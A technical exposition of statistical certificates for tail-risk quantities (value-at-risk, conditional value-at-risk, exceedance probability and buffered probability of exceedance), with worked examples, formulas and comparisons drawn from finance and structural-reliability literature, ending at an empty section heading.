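# Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and exceedance probability as certified quantities

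## What is a certificate for a tail quantity, and which four quantities are compared?

A statistical safety certificate is an upper bound on a measure of how badly a system can perform. A tester computes the bound from a limited number of trials and states the chance that it is wrong. Such bounds matter for systems that nobody can test exhaustively, such as bank portfolios, bridges, nuclear plants or software trained on data. For these systems, the tail of the distribution, meaning the small share of outcomes with the largest losses, is often of much more interest than the average result.

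A certificate bounds a single number, so certifying the tail of a loss distribution requires choosing a number to describe it. This section compares four. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level that the system exceeds with at most a chosen small probability. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes that together have that same probability. The exceedance probability is the chance that the loss goes above a chosen threshold. The buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) is the probability of the tail whose average loss equals that threshold.

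### Loss, sample and bound

The loss L is a number for each outcome of running the system, larger for worse outcomes. It can be an amount of money, the distance by which a vehicle overshoots a stop line, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Its distribution function F(z) = P(L ≤ z) gives the probability that the loss is at most z. A tester who knew F could compute all four quantities and would need no certificate. In practice, the tester does not know F and has only n losses drawn independently from it.

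Let q be the true value of the chosen quantity. A certificate is a number U, computed from the sample, for which

P(U ≥ q) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the sample. The true value q is fixed but unknown, while U varies from sample to sample. The bound is one-sided because only an underestimate is dangerous. A needlessly large U may cost money or delay a launch, but "q is at most U" is still true.

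A certificate for any of the four quantities has to include a margin for the error in estimating it from a sample. The natural estimate treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution. Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev (2015), in *Estimation and Asymptotics for Buffered Probability of Exceedance*, proved that for bPOE this estimate is never too high on average and is generally too low. For exponentially distributed losses, it is too low by about 1/(2n) on average, where n is the sample size. The estimate is also zero whenever the threshold is at or above the largest loss in the sample, however likely larger losses are.

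### The tail level and the confidence error

The statement "with 95% confidence, the loss exceeds 10 in at most 1% of uses" contains two probabilities, which readers easily confuse.

The 1% is the tail level α, which describes the system in operation. Over a million uses, about 10,000 losses above 10 would be consistent with the certificate. The other 5% is the confidence error δ, which describes the test. The test happened once, so if its result is false, it is false for all million uses, and the real rate of large losses may be anything above 1%. More testing can lower δ, or tighten the bound at the same δ, but it cannot change how often the system produces large losses.

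Suppose a tester runs ten trials and none of the losses exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. A system whose losses exceed the threshold with probability 0.25 would still pass all ten trials with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 0.056. A tester who accepts δ = 0.05 therefore cannot rule that system out, and the tightest upper bound on the exceedance probability that the trials support is about 0.26. With δ = 0.2, the same trials support a bound of about 0.15, but only because the tester accepts a larger risk that the bound is wrong.

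If U is a certificate for VaR at level α, the probability that the next loss exceeds U is at most α + δ, taken over both the test and the next use. This bound is 6% both for α = 0.01 with δ = 0.05 and for α = 0.05 with δ = 0.01, but these are quite different guarantees for a system that will run a million times.

The term "confidence level" adds to the confusion. In finance it usually means 1 − α, as in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008), but in statistics it means 1 − δ. A bank's "99% VaR" is therefore a quantile of a loss distribution, and the 99% includes no allowance for sampling error.

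### The four quantities on ten outcomes

The exact definitions are easiest to follow on a small distribution. Suppose a system has ten equally likely outcomes, and assume for now that these are its full, known distribution rather than a sample.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Probability of a larger loss | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

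**Value-at-risk** at tail level α is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(α) = min{z : P(L > z) ≤ α}.

The value-at-risk VaR(α) is the (1 − α)-quantile of the loss. For α = 0.2, a level of 4 is too low because losses above 4 have probability 0.3, which is more than 0.2. Losses above 6 have probability 0.1, so VaR(0.2) = 6.

**Conditional value-at-risk** is the average over the worst α of the distribution. The worst fifth of ten outcomes is two outcomes, the 18 and one of the 6s, so CVaR(0.2) = 12. The general definition averages VaR over all tail levels from 0 up to α:

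CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, call an integral of this form the most fundamental way to write CVaR. They describe VaR as the minimum loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss among them.

**The exceedance probability** at threshold v is P(L > v). For v = 10, only the loss of 18 exceeds the threshold, so the probability is 0.1. The strict inequality matters when a loss can equal the threshold. In the table, P(L > 6) is 0.1, but P(L ≥ 6) is 0.3.

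**The buffered probability of exceedance** (bPOE) at threshold v is the tail level at which CVaR equals v. For v = 10, bPOE is 0.3, because the worst three outcomes (18, 6 and 6) average 10. Such a tail level exists when v lies strictly between the mean loss and the largest possible loss. Outside that range, Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev set bPOE to 1 when v is at or below the mean (4 in the table) and to 0 when v is at or above the largest possible loss (18). Some papers use a slightly different "upper" variant, which is the same as this one for continuous losses.

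### When the quantile falls on an atom

The calculation of CVaR(0.2) used only one of the two 6s. This needs a justification, because nothing distinguishes the two outcomes. A value with positive probability is an atom of the distribution. The atom at 6 has probability 0.2, but the worst fifth of the distribution can include only half of that probability.

For continuous losses there are no atoms, and CVaR is simply the mean loss given that the loss is at or above VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out what should replace that phrase in the general case. Two tempting readings bracket the right one. The mean of losses at or above VaR, which they name lower CVaR, includes the whole atom and gives (18 + 6 + 6)/3 = 10. The mean of losses strictly above VaR, upper CVaR, leaves the atom out entirely and gives 18. The first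 covers 30% of the distribution and the second 10%, though the question was about 20%. Their definition splits the atom and takes only as much of it as the tail level allows:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) · [ (α − P(L > VaR(α))) · VaR(α) + sum of p·z over all losses z above VaR(α) ],

where p is the probability of the loss z. For α = 0.2 this is (0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 18)/0.2 = 12. The cut may also go through a single outcome. At α = 0.25 the tail takes one and a half of the 6s, and CVaR is (0.15 × 6 + 0.1 × 18)/0.25 = 10.8. When α is smaller than the probability of the largest loss, as with α = 0.05 here, VaR and CVaR both equal that largest loss.

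Splitting also keeps CVaR stable. When α falls from 0.30 to 0.29 in the table, VaR jumps from 4 to 6, lower CVaR from 8.5 to 10, and upper CVaR from 10 to 18, while CVaR moves only from 10 to about 10.14. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR is always continuous in the tail level.

This matters for certificates because a pass/fail loss consists entirely of atoms. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, take a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.2. Failures make up half of the worst fifth of outcomes, so CVaR is 0.5. VaR is 0, and the two averages that don't split the atom would have given 0.1 and 1.

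### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR seems to require VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this, at first for continuous losses; their later paper extended it to all loss distributions with a finite mean:

CVaR(α) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α }.

Here (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. For the ten outcomes and α = 0.2 the expression in braces takes these values:

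| t | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t + E[(L − t)⁺]/0.2 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The minimum is 12, the CVaR found above, and it occurs at t = 6, which is VaR(0.2). Rockafellar and Royset interpret t as a reserve that an owner sets aside today. Each unit of reserve costs one unit for certain, and each unit of expected loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α, here five. Raising the reserve slightly saves money only in outcomes where the loss exceeds it, so the expected saving per unit is P(L > t)/α. This saving is greater than the cost as long as P(L > t) is greater than α. Raising the reserve is therefore worthwhile until t reaches VaR(α), which is defined as the smallest t at which P(L > t) is α or below.

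If P(L > t) equals α over an interval of t, raising t increases and decreases the function being minimised by equal amounts, so the function stays at its minimum throughout the interval. With α = 0.3, every t from 4 to 6 gives the minimum value of 10, and VaR is the left end of the interval, t = 4.

Since CVaR is the minimum over t in this formula, any t, even a badly chosen one, gives a value that is at least CVaR. A tester can therefore certify an upper bound on CVaR by fixing t in advance and bounding the ordinary mean E[(L − t)⁺] from above. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) presents this formula alongside a matching one for bPOE: the minimum, over t below v, of E[(L − t)⁺]/(v − t). A quantile again attains the minimum, this time the one whose tail level equals bPOE.

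### How the four fit together

The four quantities come from combining two choices. The first is whether to fix a probability and report a loss, or fix a loss and report a probability. The second is whether to describe the tail by the point where it begins or by its average.

| | Tail described by its starting point | Tail described by its average |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the probability α, report a loss | VaR (6 at α = 0.2) | CVaR (12 at α = 0.2) |
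| Fix the loss v, report a probability | Exceedance probability (0.1 at v = 10) | bPOE (0.3 at v = 10) |

The two entries in each column are inverse functions of each other, so a requirement on one can be restated as a requirement on the other. The exceedance probability at v is at most α exactly when VaR(α) is at most v. Likewise, bPOE at v is at most α exactly when CVaR(α) is at most v. Rockafellar and Royset state both equivalences for structures, with v = 0. For example, a certificate that VaR(0.01) is at most 10 also certifies that the loss exceeds 10 with probability at most 0.01. The two entries in a column differ in which number the tester fixes beforehand and which comes from the data.

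No such translation exists between the columns. Suppose a rule sets v = 10 and α = 0.2. The ten-outcome system meets the rule in the left column, since 0.1 is below 0.2 and 6 is below 10, but fails it in the right column, since 0.3 is above 0.2 and 12 is above 10.

VaR comes from finance, where the Basel I and Basel II banking rules built on it. CVaR arose there too at the end of the 1990s, out of dissatisfaction with VaR. Exceedance probabilities are the traditional measure in structural reliability, the branch of engineering that studies whether structures withstand uncertain loads. An engineer defines a limit-state function g, for instance the load on a bar minus its capacity, and the failure probability is P(g > 0). Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures*, proposed a buffered version of that probability, and Uryasev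 and several co-authors later extended it from a threshold of zero to any threshold. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) explains the reasoning. Probabilities are the inverses of quantiles, so if CVaR improves on the quantile, its inverse may improve on the probability.

These literatures use inconsistent names, which makes comparing them error-prone. CVaR is also called "expected shortfall" and, in engineering, the "superquantile". Rockafellar and Uryasev at first listed "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as synonyms too. Three years later they distinguished these three terms, because they denote different numbers when the loss distribution has atoms. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, likewise found that most definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous losses but can differ when the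 distribution has jumps.

Signs and levels vary as well. Acerbi and Tasche work with profits, so their worst cases are the smallest values. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applies CVaR to an investor's final wealth, where a larger CVaR is better. Some structural engineers count g < 0 as failure, others g > 0. The same tail may have α = 0.05 or α = 0.95, depending on whether α is the tail fraction or the confidence level. The tutorial by Sarykalin and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It defines α as the confidence level but reproduces an integral for expected shortfall in which α is the tail fraction. Under the tutorial's own definitions, that formula at α = 0.95 averages the smallest 95% of losses.

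## What does a bound on a quantile or on a tail average rule out?

A bound on VaR limits how often large losses occur but not how large they are. A bound on CVaR limits frequency and size together, so the larger a loss is, the less probable it has to be, but it still doesn't set a maximum loss.

### Quantile bounds and exceedance bounds

VaR(α) is the smallest level that the loss L exceeds with probability at most α, so "VaR(α) is at most v" is equivalent to "the loss exceeds v with probability at most α". If P(L > v) ≤ α, then v is one such level, so the smallest of them is at most v. Conversely, if VaR(α) ≤ v, then every loss above v is also above VaR(α), so P(L > v) ≤ P(L > VaR(α)) ≤ α.

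Sarykalin and colleagues point out that some fields prefer to write such a limit as a constraint on a probability and others as a constraint on VaR. The two statements are equivalent, so the choice makes no difference to a certificate, including its confidence error δ.

Both statements concern losses strictly above v. If a loss of exactly v counts as a failure, the tester needs a bound on P(L ≥ v) instead.

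### Equal VaR, unequal tails

Systems A and B below behave identically in 99% of uses. In the other 1%, B loses a thousand times as much as A.

| | 90% of uses | 9% of uses | 1% of uses | VaR(0.01) | CVaR(0.01) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1.1 |
| System B | 0 | 10 | 20,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 200.9 |

For both systems, losses above 10 have probability 0.01, and losses above any smaller non-negative level have probability 0.1, so VaR(0.01) is 10. Raising B's worst loss to 20 million would not change this. Testing may not reveal the difference either, because each system has a 37% chance of producing no loss above 10 in 100 trials, and the tester then has no evidence of which system produced the data.

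VaR can even rank systems the wrong way round. Suppose system C loses 11 in 2% of uses and nothing otherwise. Its VaR(0.01) is 11, so a limit of 10 on VaR(0.01) rejects C and accepts B.

*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, by Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, gives a financial version of the example. Two portfolios are each worth 1,000 euros and have a VaR(0.05) of 100 euros. One loses exactly 100 euros in its worst 5% of cases, while the other has no limit on what it can lose. VaR is the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, but the paper notes that people often mistake it for the maximum. It also describes "protection sellers", who earn small amounts most of the time and occasionally pay out very large ones. A seller who collects a premium of 1 and has a 4% chance of losing 10,000 has a VaR(0.05) of −1, which looks like a safe profit.

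A VaR limit does not cap the size of losses beyond the quantile. This matters more when someone designs a system to meet the limit, because one way to meet it is to move losses beyond the quantile. In a case study by Sarykalin and colleagues, the portfolio with the lowest VaR had a maximum loss about 20% larger than that of the portfolio with the lowest CVaR.

Engineering rules that limit an exceedance probability also leave the size of the exceedance unlimited. Uryasev and Pertaia (2019), in *How to Supplement the Safety Requirements*, cite nuclear rules under which a plant may exceed a specified release of radiation only once in, say, 10,000 years. They add that, to their knowledge, the Fukushima accident violated no safety requirement.

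Uryasev and Pertaia give an example from materials testing that needs a correction. An "A-basis" value for a material is a 95% lower confidence bound on the first percentile of its strength. They suppose that 1,000 ceramic test pieces pass certification and that nine are then replaced by pieces with zero strength. They argue that the certification would still be valid because nine pieces are less than 1%. This is true of the sample's first percentile, but a confidence bound must be lower to allow for sampling error. For 1,000 pieces and no assumption about the distribution, the bound is the strength of the fifth-weakest piece, which would now be zero. The argument does work with four zero-strength pieces. The certified strength would then fall only to that of the weakest of the other 996, even though one piece in 250 has no strength.

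### What a bound on CVaR adds

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same tail level. If CVaR(α) is at most c, then VaR(α) is too, and the loss exceeds c with probability at most α. For losses further out, the CVaR bound gives more. If the loss is never negative, then for every t above c:

P(L ≥ t) ≤ αc/t.

To prove this, let p be the probability of a loss of at least t. If p were α or more, the worst α fraction of outcomes would consist entirely of losses of at least t, so CVaR(α) would be at least t, which is more than its bound c. So p is below α, and the worst α fraction includes every loss of at least t. These losses contribute at least pt to the integral of VaR(u) from 0 to α, and the rest of the tail contributes at least zero because no loss is negative. The integral equals α times CVaR(α), which is at most αc, so pt ≤ αc.

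The argument is Markov's inequality applied to the tail. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative loss with mean at most m reaches t with probability at most m/t. A bound of 10 on the mean alone therefore gives 10/t, while a bound of 10 on CVaR(0.01) gives 0.1/t, which is a hundred times smaller.

| Loss of at least | Probability if VaR(0.01) ≤ 10 | Probability if CVaR(0.01) ≤ 10 | Expected number per million uses if CVaR(0.01) ≤ 10 |
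|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.005 | at most 5,000 |
| 50 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.002 | at most 2,000 |
| 100 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.001 | at most 1,000 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0001 | at most 100 |
| 100,000 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.000001 | at most 1 |

No limit in the CVaR columns can be tightened without more information, because a system that loses t with probability αc/t, and otherwise loses nothing, has a CVaR of exactly c. But no single system with a CVaR of 10 can reach the limit at every t, because if P(L ≥ t) were 0.1/t for all t above 10, CVaR would be infinite. A system can therefore satisfy every row of the table and still violate the CVaR bound, even though the bound implies every row.

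The inequality can fail if losses can be negative. Suppose a system loses 1,000 with probability 0.009 and gains 8,900 otherwise. Nine-tenths of its worst 1% of outcomes are losses of 1,000 and one-tenth are gains of 8,900, so CVaR(0.01) is 900 − 890 = 10. The inequality would wrongly limit the probability of losing 1,000 to 0.0001. If gains never exceed m, adding m to every loss makes them all non-negative, and the bound becomes α(c + m)/(t + m).

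A tester with more information about the tail can get a tighter upper bound on P(L ≥ t) than αc/t. Pinelis (2013), in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles*, considers the case where the tester knows the expected excess E[(L − s)⁺] at every level s. The best possible upper bound is then bPOE, the inverse function of CVaR.

However, a CVaR bound can be a very loose bound on VaR. Pinelis studied distributions whose tail probability P(L ≥ x) falls roughly like x⁻ʳ, where a small r means a heavy tail. For r above 1, his result implies that the ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches r/(r − 1) as α goes to zero. This limit is 1.25 for r = 5, 2 for r = 2 and 11 for r = 1.1. For lighter tails, such as the normal distribution's, the ratio approaches 1.

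*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) compares such bounds on an object-recognition task with losses between 0 and 1. Its best bound on CVaR(0.1) was about 0.42, whereas a direct bound on VaR(0.1) was about 0.17. Bounding the quantile from the mean by Markov's inequality gave a looser result still, turning a bound of 0.097 on the mean into 0.97 on the quantile.

Replacing VaR with CVaR at the same α and the same limit therefore makes a rule stricter, sometimes by a large factor. A larger α for CVaR can offset this. In a credit-risk example that Sarykalin and colleagues cite, CVaR at α = 0.05 equals VaR at α = 0.01.

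### Single losses far above the CVaR bound

Suppose a system loses 100,000 once in a million uses on average and nothing otherwise. The worst 1% of a million uses is 10,000 uses. On average, one of them loses 100,000 and the rest lose nothing, so CVaR(0.01) is 10. The system satisfies a CVaR bound of 10 even though its worst loss is 10,000 times as large. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one loss of 100,000 is about 63%.

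This is possible because the bound limits the product of a loss's size and its probability. For α = 0.01 and c = 10, that product can't exceed 0.1, so the bound still allows a very large loss if it is rare enough. Choosing a smaller α makes CVaR more sensitive to rare losses. For this system, CVaR at α = 0.000001 is 100,000.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on who bears it. An insurer that covers a million uses from one fund can conclude from the CVaR bound that the worst 1% of outcomes will cost at most 100,000 in expectation. A VaR bound would not give it such a figure. An operator that would go bankrupt from a single loss of 50,000 cannot average over uses in this way, but the CVaR bound limits the probability of such a loss to two in a million per use.

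### From a quantile bound to a bound on CVaR

Going in the other direction requires a support bound B, a value that the loss never exceeds. If losses above v have probability p ≤ α, and no loss exceeds B, then

CVaR(α) ≤ v + (p/α)(B − v).

The proof uses the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula, which implies that CVaR(α) is at most t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α for any t. We set t = v. The excess (L − v)⁺ is positive only when the loss is above v, which happens with probability p, and it is never more than B − v. Its mean is therefore at most p(B − v), so CVaR(α) is at most v + p(B − v)/α. A system that loses B with probability p and v otherwise attains this bound.

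For α = 0.01 and v = 10, the bound on CVaR takes these values:

| Probability p of a loss above 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 | B = 1,000,000 | No B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 19 | 109 | 100,009 | none |
| 0.0001 | 10.9 | 19.9 | about 10,010 | none |

A certificate for VaR(0.01) provides the top row, where the bound on CVaR is B, the largest possible loss. This adds no information about CVaR, because the average of the worst losses can never exceed B. To learn anything about CVaR(0.01), the tester has to show that p is well below 0.01. With B = 1,000, certifying that CVaR(0.01) is at most 20 requires p to be at most about 0.0001, a hundredth of the tail level.

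Without B, no positive p is small enough. Suppose a system loses M in one use in a million and 10 in every other use. VaR(0.01) is 10 for every M above 10, but CVaR(0.01) grows without limit as M grows. It is about 110 if M is a million and about 100,010 if M is a billion.

Some losses have a natural upper bound B. A pass/fail loss is never more than 1, for example, and the strength of a ceramic piece can't be less than zero. Suppose 0.4% of pieces are weaker than some strength s, and let the loss be minus the strength, so that B = 0. Then, by the inequality, the weakest 1% of pieces have an average strength of at least 0.6s, even if every piece weaker than s has zero strength.

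Financial losses and the consequences of accidents may have no credible B, but an assumed shape for the distribution can take its place. If losses are normally distributed, VaR(0.01) is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR(0.01) is 2.67, so the two are close. However, the guarantee then depends on the shape of the far tail, where the sample has the fewest observations. Sarykalin and colleagues advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail.

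### Bounding several quantiles at once

Sarykalin and colleagues remark that it may take several VaRs at different levels to describe tail risk adequately. Since CVaR(α) is the average of VaR(u) over u from 0 to α, bounds on VaR at several levels below α limit most of that average.

Suppose no loss exceeds 1,000, and a tester has shown that VaR(0.005) ≤ 20, VaR(0.001) ≤ 50 and VaR(0.0001) ≤ 200. VaR(u) rises as u falls, so it is at most 20 for u from 0.005 to 0.01, at most 50 from 0.001 to 0.005, and at most 200 from 0.0001 to 0.001. Below 0.0001, the only limit is B. This gives

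CVaR(0.01) ≤ (0.005 × 20 + 0.004 × 50 + 0.0009 × 200 + 0.0001 × 1,000)/0.01 = 58.

A bound on VaR(0.01) alone would have given 1,000. Adding it to the three quantile bounds used here would not improve the result, because the average runs over smaller tail levels, where VaR may be higher. The three bounds reduce the dependence on B but do not remove it. If B were a million, they would give no better than about 10,048, and without B they would give no bound on the average.

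Snell and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method. They bound the loss distribution at every observed loss, assign all the remaining probability to B, and compute CVaR for the resulting worst-case distribution. The result is valid only if all the bounds hold at once. If three separate bounds can each fail with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 0.15, so the tester has to divide δ among the bounds or use a method that controls the joint error.

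The choice of method greatly affected the bound in their object-recognition experiment, where B was 1 and the measured CVaR(0.1) was about 0.21. Dividing δ over a grid of quantiles gave a bound of 0.454, and a joint method that concentrates on the upper tail gave 0.419. Another joint method, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, gave 0.971, little better than the trivial bound of 1.

A plain average of a few quantiles cannot replace this calculation. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, approximate CVaR(α) by averaging VaR at the levels α, 0.75α, 0.5α and 0.25α. They did this to check forecasts of CVaR rather than to certify it, and they require someone to inspect the most extreme observations by hand. Each of the four values is the lowest VaR in its quarter of the tail, so the average is never above CVaR and may be far below it. For the system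 that loses 100,000 once in a million uses, all four quantiles are zero at α = 0.01, while CVaR is 10.

A set of quantile bounds can still be more informative than a CVaR bound about some losses. If VaR(0.0001) is at most 200, a loss above 200 has probability at most 0.0001, whereas a CVaR(0.01) of at most 10 only limits that probability to 0.0005. The CVaR bound falls for larger losses, reaching 0.0001 at a loss of 1,000, and is stronger beyond that because the quantile bound stays at 0.0001 for all losses up to B.

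## What does buffered probability of exceedance add to an ordinary exceedance probability?

Unlike the ordinary exceedance probability P(L > v), the buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) depends on how large the losses above the threshold v are. It is never smaller than P(L > v), and it rises if the losses above v grow. It can also rise if losses below v move closer to v, even when those losses are harmless.

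### The formula and the bound

For any threshold below the largest possible loss,

bPOE(v) = min over a ≥ 0 of E[(a(L − v) + 1)⁺].

This is the earlier formula, the minimum of E[(L − t)⁺]/(v − t) over t below v, with a = 1/(v − t). *Higher-Moment Buffered Probability* (Kouri, 2019) derives it from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. bPOE is defined as the smallest probability π for which CVaR(π) is at most v, which holds exactly when some t satisfies t + E[(L − t)⁺]/π ≤ v. If losses above v are possible, such a t must lie below v, so the inequality rearranges to π ≥ E[(L − t)⁺]/(v − t). The smallest π is then the minimum of the right-hand side over t below v.

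The formula also gives a short proof that bPOE is at least P(L > v). The function (a(L − v) + 1)⁺ is zero for low losses, then rises in a straight line that passes through 1 at L = v. It is never negative and is at least 1 when L > v, so its mean is at least P(L > v) for every a, including the minimizing a.

For the ten-outcome system of the first section and v = 10, the mean of the hinge takes these values:

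| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the hinge | 1 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The minimum, 0.3, is the bPOE, and all the values are above the exceedance probability of 0.1. Even a poor choice of a gives a valid upper bound on both quantities.

As the first section noted, bPOE at v is at most α exactly when CVaR(α) is at most v, where α is the tail probability, so a certificate for either statement also certifies the other. Uryasev and Pertaia also write α on both sides, but they define it as a confidence level such as 0.99. The limit on bPOE should then be 1 − α, or 0.01, whereas their statement as written would allow 0.99.

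The formula needs an exception when v equals the largest possible loss and that loss has positive probability. No loss exceeds v, so bPOE is 0 by definition, but the formula gives the probability of the largest loss, which is 0.1 at v = 18 in the ten-outcome system. *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2019) treats this case separately, and *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability* (Royset and Byun, 2021) uses the formula only when the failure probability is positive. A tester who uses the formula everywhere overstates bPOE in this case, which is safer than understating it. The value it gives at the largest loss is P(L ≥ v), which is the relevant probability if a loss of exactly v counts as a failure.

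### The buffer below the threshold

For continuous losses, bPOE is the sum of two probabilities:

bPOE(v) = P(L > v) + P(λ ≤ L ≤ v).

Here λ is the level above which losses average v. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) describes the second term as the probability of near-failure. Rockafellar and Royset call the region between λ and v a buffer zone. The zone extends down from v until the total shortfall of the losses below v equals the total excess of the losses above it. In the ten-outcome system, the loss of 18 is 8 above the threshold of 10, and the two losses of 6 are each 4 below it, so the buffer adds 0.2 to the exceedance probability of 0.1.

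In an example from Rockafellar and Uryasev, about 4% of the hurricanes that reach land in the United States cause more than $50 billion of damage, and the worst 10% cause $50 billion on average. At a threshold of $50 billion, the exceedance probability is 0.04 and bPOE is 0.10.

If the worst loss in the ten-outcome system grows from 18 to 34, bPOE at v = 10 rises from 0.3 to 0.525, while the exceedance probability stays at 0.1. When the worst loss reaches 78, the mean loss is 10 and bPOE is at its maximum of 1, so a worst loss of a million gives the same bPOE. For a system that loses M > v with probability p and nothing otherwise, bPOE is pM/v, capped at 1.

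Rockafellar and Royset illustrate the buffered probability with a normally distributed limit state, where values above 0 mean failure. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the failure probability is 0.16. The outcomes above −0.70 average 0 and have a total probability of 0.38, so the buffered probability is 0.38. More than half of that comes from outcomes between −0.70 and 0, in which the structure does not fail.

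Their second example compares two designs that must carry a load of 100. Both have a mean strength of 150 and the same failure probability, but strength follows a triangular distribution in one design and a normal distribution in the other.

| | Triangular strength | Normal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 4.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.29 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability that strength falls short of the load by more than 2 | 0 | 2.63 × 10⁻⁴ |
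| Strengths in the buffer zone | 100 to 100.8 | 100 to 104.2 |
| Buffered failure probability | 9.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻³ |

The triangular design has the lower buffered probability, and its shortfall can never exceed 1.6. In the normal design, about 61% of failures involve a shortfall of more than 2. But the buffered probabilities differ by only 17%, which is small given how much the failures differ in severity.

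bPOE depends on how large the exceedances are relative to the distances of the safe outcomes from the threshold v, not on the exceedances' absolute size. If every loss moves 1,000 times as far from v, staying on the same side, the exceedances become 1,000 times as large but bPOE stays the same, because dividing a by 1,000 restores the original hinge. A larger bPOE at the same failure probability therefore does not by itself mean larger exceedances in dollars or metres.

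### The ratio of bPOE to the exceedance probability

For exponentially distributed losses with mean m, the losses above any level t ≥ 0 exceed it by m on average. The tail above v − m therefore averages v, and

bPOE(v) = P(L > v − m) = e · P(L > v).

The ratio is e, about 2.718, whatever the mean. Uryasev and Pertaia state this for every threshold v, but it holds only when v is at least the mean loss m. Below m, bPOE is 1.

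For a Pareto distribution of index a, the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ. If a is above 1, the losses above t average at/(a − 1). This average equals v when t = v(a − 1)/a, which gives

bPOE(v) = (a/(a − 1))ᵃ · P(L > v)

for thresholds at or above the mean. The ratio is 4 at a = 2 and grows without limit as a approaches 1. At a = 1 or below, the mean loss is infinite and bPOE is 1 at every threshold.

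Norton and colleagues derive both results and extend them to the generalized Pareto family, for which the ratio is (1 − ξ)^(−1/ξ). The shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a Pareto tail and negative for distributions with a largest possible loss. An exponential tail is the limit as ξ approaches 0.

| Loss distribution | Ratio of bPOE to exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 |
| Density that falls linearly to zero at the largest loss | 2.25 |
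| Normal, threshold three standard deviations above the mean | about 2.6 |
| Exponential | 2.72 |
| Pareto, a = 5 | 3.05 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 4 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | about 14 |
| Pareto, a = 1.01 | about 106 |

The second row is for the triangular design above. The normal value comes from Kouri's calculations, where the figures for thresholds one and two standard deviations above the mean give ratios of about 2.40 and 2.55.

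The exponential distribution separates lighter tails from heavier ones in this table. To see why, let Y = L − λ be the excess over λ for losses above λ. These losses average v, so Y has mean v − λ, and P(L > v)/bPOE(v) is the probability that Y exceeds its mean. Let G(y) be the probability that Y exceeds y. For continuous losses, G(Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so ln G(Y) has mean −1. If ln G is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, then by Jensen's inequality ln G at the mean of Y is at least −1. Y therefore exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/e, and the ratio bPOE(v)/P(L > v) is at most e. If ln G is convex, as it is for a Pareto tail, the inequality reverses and this ratio is at least e.

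Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities*, studied losses that are averages of n independent terms. They proved that, under certain conditions, the ordinary and buffered probabilities shrink at the same exponential rate as n grows. The ratio of the buffered to the ordinary probability therefore cannot grow exponentially in n, but the result does not determine that ratio.

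In two engineering problems that Rockafellar and Royset solved, a steel truss and part of a car body, the ratio of the buffered failure probability to the ordinary one varied from about 1.9 to 5.1. Both extremes came from designs of the car part that had similar weights. An engineer therefore cannot infer the buffered probability by multiplying the ordinary one by a standard factor.

### Quasi-convexity and design

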